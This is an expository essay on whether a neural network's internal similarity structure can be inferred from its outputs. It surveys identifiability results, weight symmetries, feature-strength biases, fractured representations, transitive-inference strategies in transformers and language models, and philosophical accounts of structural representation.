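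The diversity condition requires a model to use all the dimensions of its last hidden layer. If that layer has M units, the model needs M + 1 labels for which subtracting one readout vector from the other M gives M linearly independent vectors. It also needs M + 1 inputs whose activation vectors meet the same requirement. Nielsen and colleagues consider the condition easy for GPT-2 to satisfy, because its vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens and the model has only thousands of dimensions.

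To see why the theorem holds, compare the probability of a label y with that of a fixed label y₀:

log p(y | x) − log p(y₀ | x) = f(x)·(g(y) − g(y₀))

Each label gives one linear equation in the M activations, and M independent equations have exactly one solution, so anyone who knew the readout vectors could calculate the activations from the probabilities. Without the readout vectors, a large log ratio could come from large activations or from large readout weights, and the matrix A covers all the remaining possibilities.

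A linear map preserves some of the geometry. If one input lies halfway between two others in the first model, it also does in the second, and if a flat boundary separates two groups in the first, one separates them in the second. But the map can stretch some directions more than others. The linear map from network A to network B turns two equal distances into distances that differ by a factor of nine. So even knowing all of a model's probabilities isn't enough to tell which of two inputs is closer to a third. The theorem covers only the last hidden layer, and Nielsen and colleagues describe the identifiability of earlier layers as an open problem.

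### When the probabilities are only nearly equal

Two separately trained models never give exactly the same probabilities, so Nielsen and colleagues studied models whose probabilities are close, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. They proved that, however small the divergence has to be, two models can achieve it with representations that are far from being related by any linear map.

The proof rearranges the labels. Suppose a model has two hidden units and four labels. The labels' readout vectors all have length ρ and point in directions 90 degrees apart, in the order cat, dog, ship, truck around the circle. Each image's activation vector has length 1 and points in the same direction as its label's readout vector. A second model swaps dog and ship, so the order is cat, ship, dog, truck. Cats are closer to ships than to dogs in this model, and no linear map turns one arrangement into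 the other.

For an image of a cat, the two models give these probabilities:

| Readout length ρ | Cat, both models | Dog, first model | Dog, second model | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.907 | 0.045 | 0.002 | 0.13 |
| 6 | 0.995 | 0.0025 | 0.000006 | 0.015 |
| 10 | 0.9999 | 0.00005 | 0.000000002 | 0.0005 |

As ρ increases, both models put almost all their probability on the right answer and the divergence approaches zero, but the activations don't change. The probabilities of the wrong answers still show which animals or vehicles are neighbours. At ρ = 10, the first model assigns "dog" about 22,000 times the probability that the second model does, but the divergence gives such rare answers almost no weight. An experimenter who can read exact log-probabilities would notice the difference, but one who can only sample answers would need around 22,000 responses from the first model,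 on average, to get "dog" once.

Nielsen and colleagues also trained the same image network twice on CIFAR-10, with only two dimensions in the last hidden layer. The cluster of trucks lay between automobiles and ships in one network, and between automobiles and horses in the other. The two networks had nearly equal test losses (1.19 and 1.18), but their representations had a mean canonical correlation of only 0.55, where 1 would mean a linear map connects them perfectly.

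This is weaker evidence than the theorem. The two networks performed equally well, but the divergence between them was about 1.1, so their probabilities were not nearly the same. Forcing ten categories into two dimensions also leaves each cluster with few possible neighbours, whereas a normal network has far more dimensions.

To restore a guarantee, Nielsen and colleagues defined a stricter distance between models. They rescale the log-probabilities, take the difference between the two models, and measure how much it varies across inputs and across labels. The distance is the worst case, so a label with a tiny probability can matter as much as a likely one. If this distance is at most ε, the dissimilarity between the representations is at most 2Mε, on a scale where 0 means a linear map connects them exactly.

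The bound is informative only if ε is below 1/(2M), which is 0.25 for two dimensions and 0.0005 for a thousand. The CIFAR-10 networks were not close enough for it to apply. Even a small ε would not determine the distances between inputs, because the bound still allows any linear map between the representations.

### What would remove the freedom?

Braun, Grant and Saxe show where this freedom comes from, and what restricts it, in two-layer linear networks. If W₁ holds the first-layer weights and W₂ the readout weights, the response to an input x is W₂W₁x. Replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹, for any invertible matrix Q, leaves every response unchanged. Applying such a change to A gives B.

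Braun and colleagues call a solution task-specific if the training data alone determine its similarity table, and task-agnostic if the table also depends on arbitrary choices of weights. In simulations, they gradually moved networks through sets of equally good solutions. The correlation between the similarity tables of task-agnostic networks fluctuated unpredictably, even when the networks computed the same function.

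Requiring good performance on new data doesn't remove the freedom, because performance depends only on the product W₂W₁. Neither does requiring robustness to noisy inputs, since A and B respond identically to those too. But Braun and colleagues proved that when suitably scaled noise is added to the weights, the expected extra error grows with the sum of the squared activations and the squared readout weights. Solutions that minimise this sum all have the same similarity table.

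For the adding task, we can calculate this sum over the inputs a, b and c. Network C is the solution with the smallest sum.

| Network | Distance from c to a | Distance from c to b | Distance from a to b | Sensitivity to weight noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.41 | 6.0 |
| B | 0.33 | 3.00 | 3.02 | 27.3 |
| C | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0 | 4.9 |

C places a and b at the same point because they require the same response. All its distances are proportional to differences in response, so someone who knew a network was of this kind could infer its geometry from queries alone, up to an overall scale.

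Braun and colleagues found similar freedom in a nonlinear network with 1,024 hidden ReLU units, trained to recognise handwritten digits. They changed its activations for 1,024 images so that the activations together formed a picture of two elephants, while the network still predicted the same category for every training image. They could also make the similarity table task-agnostic while preserving the exact outputs, not just the categories, for example by rescaling units, duplicating them or adding units that the readout ignores. These altered networks lost accuracy faster than the original as noise in the weights increased, though duplication did less harm because it partly averages out the noise.

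### Easy features take up most of the space

The elephants show that behaviour and activations can mismatch when someone designs the weights. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) found such a mismatch in networks that they trained in the usual way, in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*.

In one experiment, a four-layer network was trained to answer two unrelated questions about 32 binary inputs. The easy question was whether a particular input was 1, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. The network learned to answer both perfectly on new inputs. But *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a later discussion of the same experiments, reports that the easy feature accounted for over 50% of the variation in the last hidden layer's activations, and the hard one for only about 5%.

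We can convert these percentages into distances because the variation due to a balanced yes-or-no feature is proportional to the squared distance between the average activations for "yes" and for "no". A tenfold difference in variation therefore means that the easy feature moves the average about √10, or 3.2, times as far as the hard one. The readout compensates with larger weights for the hard feature, so both features count equally in the output. Someone who saw only the answers would have no reason to suspect the imbalance.

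Two causes explain most of the gap. Networks usually learn easy features first, and the features they learn first take up more of the representation. Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap but didn't close it. A hard feature can also be computed in several ways that produce different activations, which spreads its contribution over more dimensions. When the researchers trained on the hard feature first and also counted every pattern of its four inputs, the gap disappeared. Features present in 10% of the training examples also took up less of the representation than equally difficult ones present in 50%.

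The weakly represented feature still affects the network's output. Lampinen and colleagues could reverse the network's answer to either question by shifting the activations along that feature's direction, and the hard feature needed a much smaller shift. A short distance can therefore matter as much to the output as a long one. The bias towards easy features has exceptions. Residual networks trained on images of single objects represented shape most strongly, although they learned it most slowly. In the simple network, the hard feature was represented slightly more strongly than the easy one when training used the Adam optimiser and moderate dropout, which switches off random units during training.

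The imbalance also distorts comparisons between networks. Lampinen and colleagues report that a network trained on both easy and hard features looked very similar to networks trained only on the easy features and very different from networks trained only on the hard ones. In some cases, networks trained on the same hard tasks looked less similar to each other than to networks trained on easier tasks. Similar activation distances are therefore poor evidence that two networks compute the same things.

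They use homomorphic encryption, a way of calculating with encrypted data without decrypting it, as an extreme case. Each step produces an encrypted result that decrypts to what the ordinary calculation would have given.

A toy version encrypts a single bit by adding an even number and a multiple of a secret number. If the secret number is 101, we can encrypt 1 as 1 + 6 + 707 = 714 or as 1 + 4 + 5,050 = 5,055, and 0 as 0 + 8 + 707 = 715. To decrypt, we divide by 101 and check whether the remainder is odd. Multiplying 714 by 715 gives 510,510, whose remainder is 56. This is even, so the result decrypts to 0, which is correct because 1 × 0 = 0. The calculation works even though 714 is close to 715, which stands for a different bit, and far from 5,055, which stands for the same bit.

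If a network calculated like this, we couldn't use the distances between its activations to infer what it treats as alike. The example proves that a network can behave in an orderly way without an orderly internal geometry, but it isn't evidence that trained networks work this way. Lampinen and colleagues note that such schemes are generally too slow for many practical purposes.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

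*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares networks that produce the same picture but developed in very different ways. Each network takes a pixel's position and outputs its colour, so a single image shows everything the network does. One network, which draws a skull, came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors chose images they liked and an evolutionary algorithm then mutated and combined the networks behind them.

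The researchers converted the evolved network into an equivalent layered one, then trained a copy of that architecture from random weights, using gradient descent, to reproduce the skull. The two networks' images look identical. In the evolved network, hidden units respond symmetrically to left and right from an early stage, and separate units correspond to features such as the eyes and mouth. The trained copy has 12 layers of irregular patterns, and symmetry appears only at the output. Two pixels in mirror-image positions should therefore have much more similar activations in the evolved network than in the copy, even though each network gives the two pixels nearly the same colour.

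Kumar and colleagues describe the copy as having a fractured entangled representation. A representation is fractured if it handles one regularity, such as symmetry, through several separate mechanisms, and entangled if features that should be independent affect each other. They call the opposite a unified factored representation, and they hypothesise that ordinary training towards a fixed objective tends to produce the fractured kind.

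They also changed individual weights and watched the image. One weight in the evolved network opened and closed the skull's mouth, and another made it wink. Changing weights in the trained copy distorted the whole picture. When the change to a weight is small, the change in each pixel is roughly proportional to that pixel's gradient with respect to the weight. The two networks therefore have different gradients despite having the same output, as A and B do.

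Kumar and colleagues found the same disorder along the main directions of variation, and when they changed the weights in random directions. This is evidence against the objection that the copy's features might be orderly but spread across units, so that rotating the activation space would reveal them. The objection matters less for distances, because rotation doesn't change Euclidean distances.

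The evidence comes from three small images, and Kumar and colleagues present their work as a position paper. They offer much less evidence about language models. GPT-3 correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three trials but got the same sum wrong three times for chickens, ducks and geese. They conclude that it used different mechanisms for the two sums, but a single adding mechanism would also explain the answers if it received a wrong number in the second case. GPT-4 no longer makes this mistake, and they acknowledge that its correct answers could come from one mechanism or several.

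Later studies have tested how general the contrast is. Do, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, found that gradient descent can produce more orderly features if the network has a suitable depth and the right connections. They repeatedly removed units that duplicated others in the same layer and retrained the rest, in one case reducing a network from 5,477 weights to 343. The remaining units showed consistent left–right symmetry. They also measured the share of weights that could change without making the image unrecognisable to a vision-language model. This share was 0 on all three images for three standard pruning methods, and only 0.05 to 0.07 for the weakest version of the new method.

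*In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) repeated the Picbreeder process with vision-language models choosing the images. In the resulting skull network, changing a weight usually altered the image smoothly, but no weight neatly controlled a feature such as the mouth or the eyes. The architecture and the route taken during training therefore both affect the internal arrangement, and some networks fall between the two extremes.

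### Further training exposes the difference

In *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, Lehman and Stanley (2026), two members of the original team, tested whether networks with the same output but different internals also learn differently. They used the function |x|, which is symmetric about zero, and built some networks by hand to encode the symmetry while training others from scratch. They then fine-tuned each network only on positive inputs, towards a slightly different slope and then back to the original, and repeated this many times before measuring the error on negative inputs.

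The hand-built networks forgot substantially less, and a small example suggests why. One network can compute |x| by adding two separate paths, one for positive and one for negative inputs. Another can compute the same function by passing that sum through one more weight, which both paths share. If every weight has a size of 1 and can be trained, a small training step at x = 1 doesn't change the first network's response at −1, but it changes the second network's response at −1 a third as much as its response at 1. Training the second network at −1 can also change its response at 1.

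Lehman and Stanley found the same advantage for Picbreeder networks over trained copies. Even the hand-built networks lost their symmetry when the new slope was too far from the old one, so the lessons have to be small. The evolved and hand-built networks might also differ from the others in ways unrelated to their representations, so Lehman and Stanley added a training penalty that transfers the orderly representation to a fresh network. This also reduced forgetting. The results support using update generalisation to detect internal differences that queries don't reveal, though here it detects shared computation rather than distance as such.

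### Does training rule out the strange cases?

Many of these examples depend on someone choosing the weights. If ordinary training always led to the same kind of solution, the others would hardly matter in practice.

For the adding task, training in small steps from tiny initial weights leads to neither A nor B. Suppose a hidden unit has incoming weights w, readout weight v and activation h. With learning rate η, a training step with error e on input x changes w by ηevx and v by ηeh. To a close approximation, w·w and v² both change by 2ηevh, so their difference stays constant. This difference is about 8.9 for B's first unit but close to zero in any network that starts with tiny weights, which rules out B. The same reasoning, applied to products of the two units' weights, rules out A. Training ends at a solution like C, where a and b share a point and distances are proportional to differences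 in response.

The reply holds fully in this case, because anyone who knows how the network was trained can infer its geometry from its responses. Braun and colleagues point out that many researchers have found a similar preference for simple, low-norm solutions in nonlinear networks. Their digit network, trained from small weights, had a similarity table that reflected the ten categories until they altered it.

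Some evidence also suggests that larger networks are more alike. Nielsen and colleagues trained small classifiers on artificial points, using 20 random starts for each of five widths from 16 to 256 units. Wider networks gave more similar probabilities by the strict measure and had more similar representations. The strong agreement between the eight language models that Schiekiera and colleagues compared is consistent with this.

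But networks can agree with each other even when their internal distances don't match their responses. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that networks might look alike mainly because the easiest features dominate all of them. In their experiments, the distances for two features differed by a factor of about three after ordinary training, even though the network output both features equally well. The proportionality that holds for C therefore doesn't extend to nonlinear networks in general.

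The solution a network tends to reach also depends on how training proceeds. Gradient descent and Picbreeder produced networks that draw the same skull but differ inside. Kumar and colleagues attribute this largely to the order in which features were discovered, since the evolved network's ancestors drew symmetric images long before they drew skulls. Changing the order in which a network learned an easy and a hard feature also changed its activations. Outsiders rarely know how a commercial model was trained, and it may have gone through several rounds of training with different data and objectives.

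Networks trained identically except for their random start also differ somewhat inside. When Nielsen and colleagues retrained their CIFAR-10 network, certain pairs of categories, such as trucks and automobiles, were consistently neighbours, while other clusters changed places. I think it's reasonable to expect the same of larger networks. The strongest similarities are likely to recur across training runs, while the finer ordering of distances is most likely to change without a visible change in accuracy.

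## Can a network generalise without using similarity?

Most of the generalisation described so far depends on similarity in a network's activations or gradients. People also generalise by applying rules. In what psychologists call transitive inference, someone who hears that Ana is taller than Ben and that Ben is taller than Cal can conclude that Ana is taller than Cal, however similar the three people are. If a language model reasons in this way, its accuracy may still vary smoothly from one pair to another, but the variation reflects how hard the rule is to apply, not how far apart the items are in the model's internal representations.

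### Two strategies with opposite curves

Pigeons, rats and monkeys also make transitive inferences, so the ability doesn't always require logic. *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks* (Russin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two strategies. In the geometric strategy, the learner gradually gives each item a position in an order and answers by comparing the positions of two items. For example, most people know that a hippopotamus is heavier than a wolf without ever having compared them. In the algebraic strategy, the learner works through the stated premises one at a time until they connect the two items.

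The strategies predict opposite effects of distance, meaning the number of places between two items in the order. Suppose a learner compares positions that are d places apart, and random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ blurs the difference. The probability of a correct answer is then:

P(correct) = Φ(d/σ)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Close positions are easy to confuse and distant ones are not, so accuracy rises with distance.

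A learner using the algebraic strategy starts from one of the two items and follows the premises in a random direction. It stops when it reaches the other item or the end of the order, which also settles the answer because the other item must lie on the opposite side. If the search needs L steps and the learner has time for only K, it guesses whenever L is greater than K:

P(correct) = 1/2 + 1/2 × P(L ≤ K)

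The table applies Russin and colleagues' assumptions to an order of nine items, with questions about only the inner seven. The noise σ is 3, and K is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 5. Questions about neighbouring items need no steps because a premise states the answer.

| Distance | Accuracy, geometric | Accuracy, algebraic | Average steps, algebraic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0 |
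| 2 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 2.50 |
| 3 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 2.75 |
| 4 | 0.91 | 0.80 | 3.00 |
| 5 | 0.95 | 0.78 | 3.25 |
| 6 | 0.98 | 0.75 | 3.50 |

The rising curve is known as the symbolic distance effect, and researchers have found it in many species.

### Does a rising curve show that the items lie on a line?

Small transformers trained only on neighbouring pairs produce the rising curve, and their activations also reflect the order. In *Emergent Ordinal Geometry in Transformers Trained on Local Comparisons* (2026), the networks arranged the items along one dimension. The separation between items and the networks' confidence both grew with distance in the order, even when accuracy had reached its ceiling. *Relational reasoning and inductive bias in transformers and large language models* (2025) reports a related arrangement for pairs of items, with neighbouring pairs near the centre of the activation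 space and distant pairs near the edges.

A learner can produce a similar curve without any such arrangement. Lippl and colleagues had already developed a mathematical theory of transitive inference in 2024, and we can work through a simple case using the kernel formula of Lippl and Stachenfeld. Suppose a learner sees pairs drawn from seven ranked items, A to G, and must answer +1 if the first item ranks higher and −1 if it ranks lower. It trains only on neighbouring pairs, in both orders. The similarity between two pairs is 1 if they are identical, 0.4 if they share one item in the same place, and 0 otherwise.

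As the kernel theory requires, the response to a new pair is a value for its first item plus a value for its second. Because every training pair appears in both orders, this sum becomes a difference:

f(first, second) = r(first) − r(second)

Solving for the training responses gives r values of 0.977, 0.465, 0.186, 0, −0.186, −0.465 and −0.977 for A to G. The learner has never seen B with D, but its response to that pair is 0.465, so it correctly ranks B higher. The average response rises from 0.58 at distance 2 to 0.81 at distance 3 and 1.95 at distance 6. If the responses were noisy, accuracy would also rise with distance.

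However, this kernel treats A as no more similar to B than to G. The order exists only in what the readout has learned, not in the representations that feed it. A rising curve is therefore evidence that the learner has a rank for each item, but it doesn't show that the items' activations are in order.

The trained pairs get a response of 1, which is higher than the average at distance 2, so accuracy should dip between distances 1 and 2. Researchers call this a memorisation effect. Pairs that include A or G also get stronger responses than others at the same distance, which is called a terminal-item effect. If the similarity of pairs that share one item is 0.5 instead of 0.4, the response equals the distance exactly and the dip disappears. *Relational reasoning and inductive bias* notes that its transformer showed the terminal-item effect but no clear memorisation effect, unlike the results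 of Lippl and colleagues. In Russin and colleagues' experiments, both transformers and people did better on trained neighbours than on pairs two places apart.

A network can succeed where a fixed kernel fails without reasoning step by step. On the hidden-group task, which kernel learners fail, Lippl and Stachenfeld found that ReLU networks with small initial weights succeeded because they learned new features during training. The networks' initial similarities could not explain how they generalised, yet they did not work through any premises.

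### The same learner can show both curves

Russin and colleagues tested small transformers, people and large language models on both kinds of problem. They first trained ten transformers to write out intermediate steps before answering problems whose premises appeared in the prompt. They then fine-tuned each transformer on neighbouring pairs from one fixed order of seven items.

Accuracy rose with the distance between items when the networks answered questions about those seven items without useful premises. It fell with distance when they answered questions about new items from premises in the prompt, and more distant pairs needed more steps. The first result is more informative because the researchers had taught the networks to reason in steps. The second result also averages accuracy over budgets of one to five steps, which disadvantages pairs that need more steps.

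The number of steps depended on which written reasoning procedure the networks had learned. With three of the four procedures, they needed more steps for distant pairs. With the fourth, they wrote down each inferred relation instead of copying the premises, and needed slightly fewer steps for distant pairs. Russin and colleagues suggest that these networks had found a shortcut. A network can therefore reason in writing without showing the expected increase in steps.

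In the first human experiment, 40 adults learned which of two pictured objects some aliens preferred. After 100 lessons on neighbouring pairs from an order of seven objects, they answered questions about those objects with the clues hidden, and about new objects with the clues visible. Accuracy rose with distance in the order for the familiar objects and fell for the new ones. Response times for new objects increased from about 5 seconds for neighbours to 15 seconds for the most distant pair, while those for familiar objects stayed between 1.7 and 3.3 seconds. Only 22 of the 40 participants showed both accuracy trends, whereas 39 slowed down with distance on the new objects.

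The researchers tested 22 open language models with 1 to 70 billion weights. For familiar items, they asked about five real-world orders, such as countries by population, without giving any premises. For new orders, they randomly assigned heights to common first names and listed the comparisons between neighbours. Four models couldn't rank the familiar items better than chance. In 15 of the other 18, accuracy rose with distance for the familiar items and fell for the new orders. Accuracy on the new orders was lower at distance 6 than at distance 1 in 15 of all 22 models.

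The models answered without writing out any reasoning, so the falling curve doesn't show that they worked through the premises. A model that can find a stated premise but otherwise guesses would also do better on neighbours than on other pairs. Russin and colleagues suggest that a model's fixed number of layers limits how many inferences it can chain before it answers.

Letting the models write gives better evidence that they reason step by step. The researchers measured how many tokens a model needed to reach 90% of its best accuracy. In 18 of 19 models, this number was higher for new orders than for familiar items, and for new orders it rose with distance. It could not be measured for three models. The researchers also examined the text produced by two of the models and found that the longer answers contained actual intermediate conclusions, with both models writing out at least 90% of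 the required inferences by 512 tokens.

### When memory and premises disagree

A model may learn one order in training and then be given a different one in the prompt. In another experiment with small transformers, one order appeared in 20% of the training problems. The researchers then gave the networks premises that agreed with this order, reversed it or shuffled it. Without written reasoning, the networks were nearly always right when the premises agreed. When the premises were reversed, they scored below chance on all but neighbouring pairs, because they still answered according to the order from training. Written reasoning gradually moved the answers towards the premises, and distant pairs needed more steps.

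Large language models showed the same conflict less consistently. The researchers tested each of the 22 models on all five real-world orders. In 81 of the 110 combinations, direct answers were more accurate when the premises matched the real-world order than when they reversed it, even though the prompt told the models to use only the comparisons given. In 98 combinations, accuracy with reversed premises increased as the models reasoned for longer.

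In a second human experiment, 99 people read statements about the weights of nine animals. The statements were true for 49 people and described a shuffled order for the other 50. Accuracy rose with distance in the first group and fell in the second. The median response time was 1.9 seconds with true statements and 10.3 seconds with shuffled ones. When the correct answer contradicted the animals' real weights, the second group was right 76% of the time for neighbours and 56–61% at greater distances. When the correct answer agreed with the real weights, they were right 95% of the time for neighbours and 83–87% at greater distances. They still drew on what they knew about animals, so their fall in accuracy with distance doesn't measure reasoning alone.

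Many more people in the shuffled group gave up or answered at chance, and the researchers left them out of the main analysis. The differences between the groups remained when the researchers included everyone who had finished, except three people who had pressed the same key too often or answered too quickly.

### Switching off one strategy at a time

The curves suggest two mechanisms, which Russin and colleagues tested by altering the networks. To disrupt the learned order, they found the direction in activation space that tracked an item's rank and erased each item's position along it at every layer. To disrupt reasoning, they disabled the attention heads that drew most on the relevant premises. Attention heads are parts of a transformer that bring information from earlier positions in the text to the current one.

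| Intervention | Direct answers about familiar items | Answers after reasoning from premises |
|---|---|---|
| Erase the rank direction | Accuracy falls | Little change |
| Disable the premise-reading heads | Little change | Accuracy falls |

The pattern held for both the small transformers in the conflict experiment and the language model Qwen3-32B. Erasing a random direction or disabling random heads had little effect on Qwen3-32B. Most studies of behaviour and geometry lack this kind of causal test. The rank direction contributes to the answers about familiar items, but the model can reason well without it.

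The separation is less clear than the table suggests. In the small transformers, reversing the rank direction reversed the answers. In Qwen3-32B, the same reversal moved the answers towards chance, and replacing the learned order with an unrelated one shifted them only slightly. Qwen3-32B therefore depends on this direction, but other parts of its activations probably carry information about rank as well. In the networks from the first transformer experiment, disabling random heads harmed reasoning roughly as much as disabling the premise-reading heads.

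Training data affects which strategy a network learns. When a few orders dominated the training problems, the small transformers remembered those orders but reasoned poorly about new ones. When all 100 orders were equally common, the opposite happened. Between these extremes, a single network could do both, so good performance on familiar items doesn't rule out the algebraic strategy.

### Does a new property follow similarity or category?

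Another way to generalise by rule is to use categories. If birds have a newly discovered hormone, then penguins have it because penguins are birds, even if they aren't typical ones. Yet a 1998 study by Sloman found that people are more willing to extend a new property from birds to robins than to penguins, although they agree that both are birds.

*Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models* (Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra, 2024) tested four language models with questions such as whether robins are "daxable" given that birds are. The invented word prevents a model from relying on facts about a real property. Half of the 4,032 pairs contained a category and one of its members, and the other half contained a category and a non-member. The non-members for each category included some that were similar to it and some that were not.

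One of the similarity measures came from human odd-one-out choices. Eagles scored 0.95 for similarity to "bird", bees 0.92 and penguins 0.82. A model that relied only on this similarity would extend a property of birds to bees before penguins. The table gives the results for pairs chosen with this measure.

| Model | Answers that match category membership | Correlation of "yes" with similarity | Intervention success, balanced pairs | Intervention success, conflicting pairs |
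|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 2B | 79% | 0.59 | 80% | 63% |
| Mistral, 7B | 80% | 0.62 | 83% | 65% |
| Llama 3, 8B | 79% | 0.68 | 80% | 63% |
| Gemma 2, 9B | 85% | 0.65 | 85% | 67% |

The models mostly answered according to category membership, but they gave "yes" a higher probability when the item was similar to the category. On average, they favoured "yes" for members with either high or low similarity to the category. Except for Llama 3, they seldom favoured it for non-members, even similar ones. The correlations between similarity and the probability of "yes" partly reflect membership, because members tend to resemble the category more than non-members do.

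The last two columns come from a causal test. Rodriguez and colleagues searched each model's activations for a subspace that carries the judgement "robins are a kind of bird". They then copied the contents of this subspace from one prompt to another. Copying from a question about birds and robins, for example, should change the answer to a question about birds and orchids from "no" to "yes". An intervention succeeds when the model gives the answer that is correct for the copied pair.

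Success fell by 17 or 18 percentage points on conflicting pairs, where members were dissimilar to the category and outsiders were similar. Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that similarity and category membership are entangled in the activations that produce the answer. But success fell by only 3 to 5 points when similarity was measured by how words are used in text. Some of the drop may come from pairs that the models get wrong even without intervention. Neither measure uses distances between the tested models' own activations, so the experiment doesn't show how well those distances would predict the answers.

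Extending a property from birds to robins is also close to deduction. The inference from robins to sparrows is less certain. Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues (2026) studied a version of it in *Latent Taxonomies*. They invented eight entities, arranged them in a tree of categories and gave entities in the same category shared properties. They mixed sentences about these properties into the continued training of several language models, without naming the categories. They also taught the models a new property for only one entity and measured the probability the models then assigned to it for others.

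The property spread more to the entity's closest relative than to entities in other categories. Removing the shared properties from the training text eliminated this difference. Entities in the same category also developed similar activations, and a clustering method could recover the whole tree from the activations of OLMo 2 1B after the training, but not before.

This is good evidence that update generalisation and activation similarity can develop together. It doesn't separate category from similarity, because the categories here consist only of shared properties, and entities that share more properties become more similar. Sobotka and colleagues changed the training text, not the activations, so the link between the activations and the spread of updates is still a correlation.

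The effect also depended on model size and the prompt. With the same training text, larger models favoured close relatives less. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that larger models memorise each fact quickly and have less need for categories. When the prompt contained enough examples that grouped the entities differently from the training text, the models extended the property according to the prompt. A researcher who measured the spread with such a prompt would therefore recover the prompt's grouping rather than the one the model learned in training.

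### Testing the curve before reading distances from it

In the algebraic column of the first table, the error rate is 0% for neighbours and 25% for items six places apart. If a researcher applied Shepard's method to this column and treated errors as a sign of similarity, the resulting map would place items from opposite ends of the order closest together and neighbours furthest apart. The responses are orderly enough to produce a map, but it would reflect the difficulty of the search rather than the similarity of the items.

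A mixture of strategies is harder to notice. If a model uses each strategy on half of the questions, its accuracy at distances 1 to 6 is 82%, 80%, 83%, 85%, 86% and 86%. The curve is nearly flat, so a researcher might conclude that the model has no ordered representation, even though it uses one for half of the questions.

A researcher can run several checks using only queries. They can remove the premises, replace familiar items with new ones, or reverse the premises and see whether the answers change to match. Plotting neighbouring pairs separately shows whether the curve depends on stated or memorised answers. Limiting the length of the written reasoning shows whether distant pairs need more of it. Even if they don't, the network could still be reasoning, given the shortcut in Russin and colleagues' transformers.

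If accuracy rises with distance when the prompt contains no premises, and direct answers are as accurate as reasoned ones, a learned order is the more likely explanation. The kernel learner would pass these checks too, even though its order is only in the readout. A researcher has to record the activations to tell whether they also contain the order, and has to erase it from them and repeat the questions to tell whether the answers depend on it.

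## What must correspond to what for the inference to hold?

Inferring internal similarity from responses means matching one set of relations with another. In 1970, Roger Shepard and Susan Chipman described the kind of match to look for, which they called second-order isomorphism. Relations among the internal states match relations among the objects, though no single state has to resemble its object. In their example, the internal state that a square produces need not be square, but it should have more in common with the state for a rectangle than with the state for a green flash or the taste of a persimmon. Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini, quoted in the blog post *Anxiety about the internal*, point out that a representation can't be a copy of its object, because a chair doesn't fit into a human skull.

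The idea suits neural networks, since a list of activations has no shape or colour, but it also limits what responses can show. Shepard's group measured how long people took to respond when they imagined an object turning. The results suggested an internal state that passes through stages corresponding to the object's intermediate orientations. Hinton notes that this close match doesn't show that the internal states have the same spatial layout as the object, and that Shepard recognised this.

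### Exact and approximate matches

Artiga (2026), in *Understanding Structural Representations*, gives a formal definition of structural correspondence, adapted from the philosopher Nicholas Shea. A function f assigns an object to each internal state and leaves no object out. The correspondence holds if, for every pair of states:

V(vᵢ, vⱼ) if and only if H(f(vᵢ), f(vⱼ))

Here V is a relation between internal states and H is a relation between objects. Suppose we show a network photographs of a mouse, a cat and a horse, and one of its units tends to be more active for heavier animals. Let H be "is lighter than" and V be "has an activation at least 1 lower than".

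| Activations | Type of match | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Mouse 1, cat 2, horse 4 | Isomorphism | Each animal has exactly one state, and all three pairs are in the right order |
| Mouse 1, cat 2, horse 4 or 4.2, depending on the photograph | Homomorphism | All pairs are in the right order, but two states stand for the horse |
| Mouse 1, cat 4, horse 3 | Approximate | Two of the three pairs are in the right order |

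A homomorphism is usually the more realistic of the two exact matches, because different photographs of a horse produce slightly different activations. But trained networks rarely match anything exactly, so researchers report how close the match is, for example as a correlation between two similarity tables.

A match also holds only for a particular relation. In the top row, the activations put the animals in the right order of weight, but the step from cat to horse is only twice the step from mouse to cat, whereas in kilograms it is more than a hundred times as large. The unit therefore preserves the order of the animals' weights but not the relative sizes of the differences between them.

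*Isomorphism in mind*, a dissertation from 2000, *Isomorphism in mind* (2000), separates several claims that researchers make with the same word.

Inferring a network's geometry from its behaviour requires the similarity structure of its responses to match that of its activations. This is the same kind of match as an isomorphism between a psychological space, such as the one Shepard recovered from responses, and a space of neural states. Saying that the geometry represents something requires a match between activations and the world, as in the claim that a representation is isomorphic to the thing it represents. Either match can hold without the other.

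### Why a match alone proves little

Many philosophers, including Cummins (1996), explain mental representation by analogy with maps. O'Brien and Opie (2004), quoted in Lee and Calder's *The many problems with S-representation (and how to solve them)* (2023), define one system as structurally resembling another when physical relations among its parts preserve some of the relations among the other's parts. On these accounts, an internal state represents a domain at least partly because of such a resemblance.

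The standard objection is that resemblances of this kind are too easy to find. The mathematician Max Newman raised a version of it in 1928. We can label any three pebbles "mouse", "cat" and "horse", and define a relation that holds only from "mouse" to "cat", from "mouse" to "horse" and from "cat" to "horse". This relation perfectly matches "is lighter than" among the animals, but the pebbles don't represent animals.

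Researchers who search a network for a match face a milder form of the problem. If a unit orders three animals at random, it has a one in six chance of ordering them by weight. Among 1,000 such units, about 167 would do so by chance. With ten animals, each unit's chance falls to one in 3,628,800. A longer list therefore makes a chance match much less likely, but it doesn't rule out a real match that plays no part in what the network does.

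The usual reply is that the system must use the correspondence. Shea, in *Millikan's Isomorphism Requirement*, presses this point against Ruth Millikan's theory of content by asking whether the isomorphisms it relies on explain anything substantive. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski (2017), in *Structural representations*, make the reply testable by treating similarity as a matter of degree and as something that can cause success. If a system uses a correspondence, worsening the match should make the system less successful, and improving it should help, at least until the burden of extra detail outweighs its benefit.

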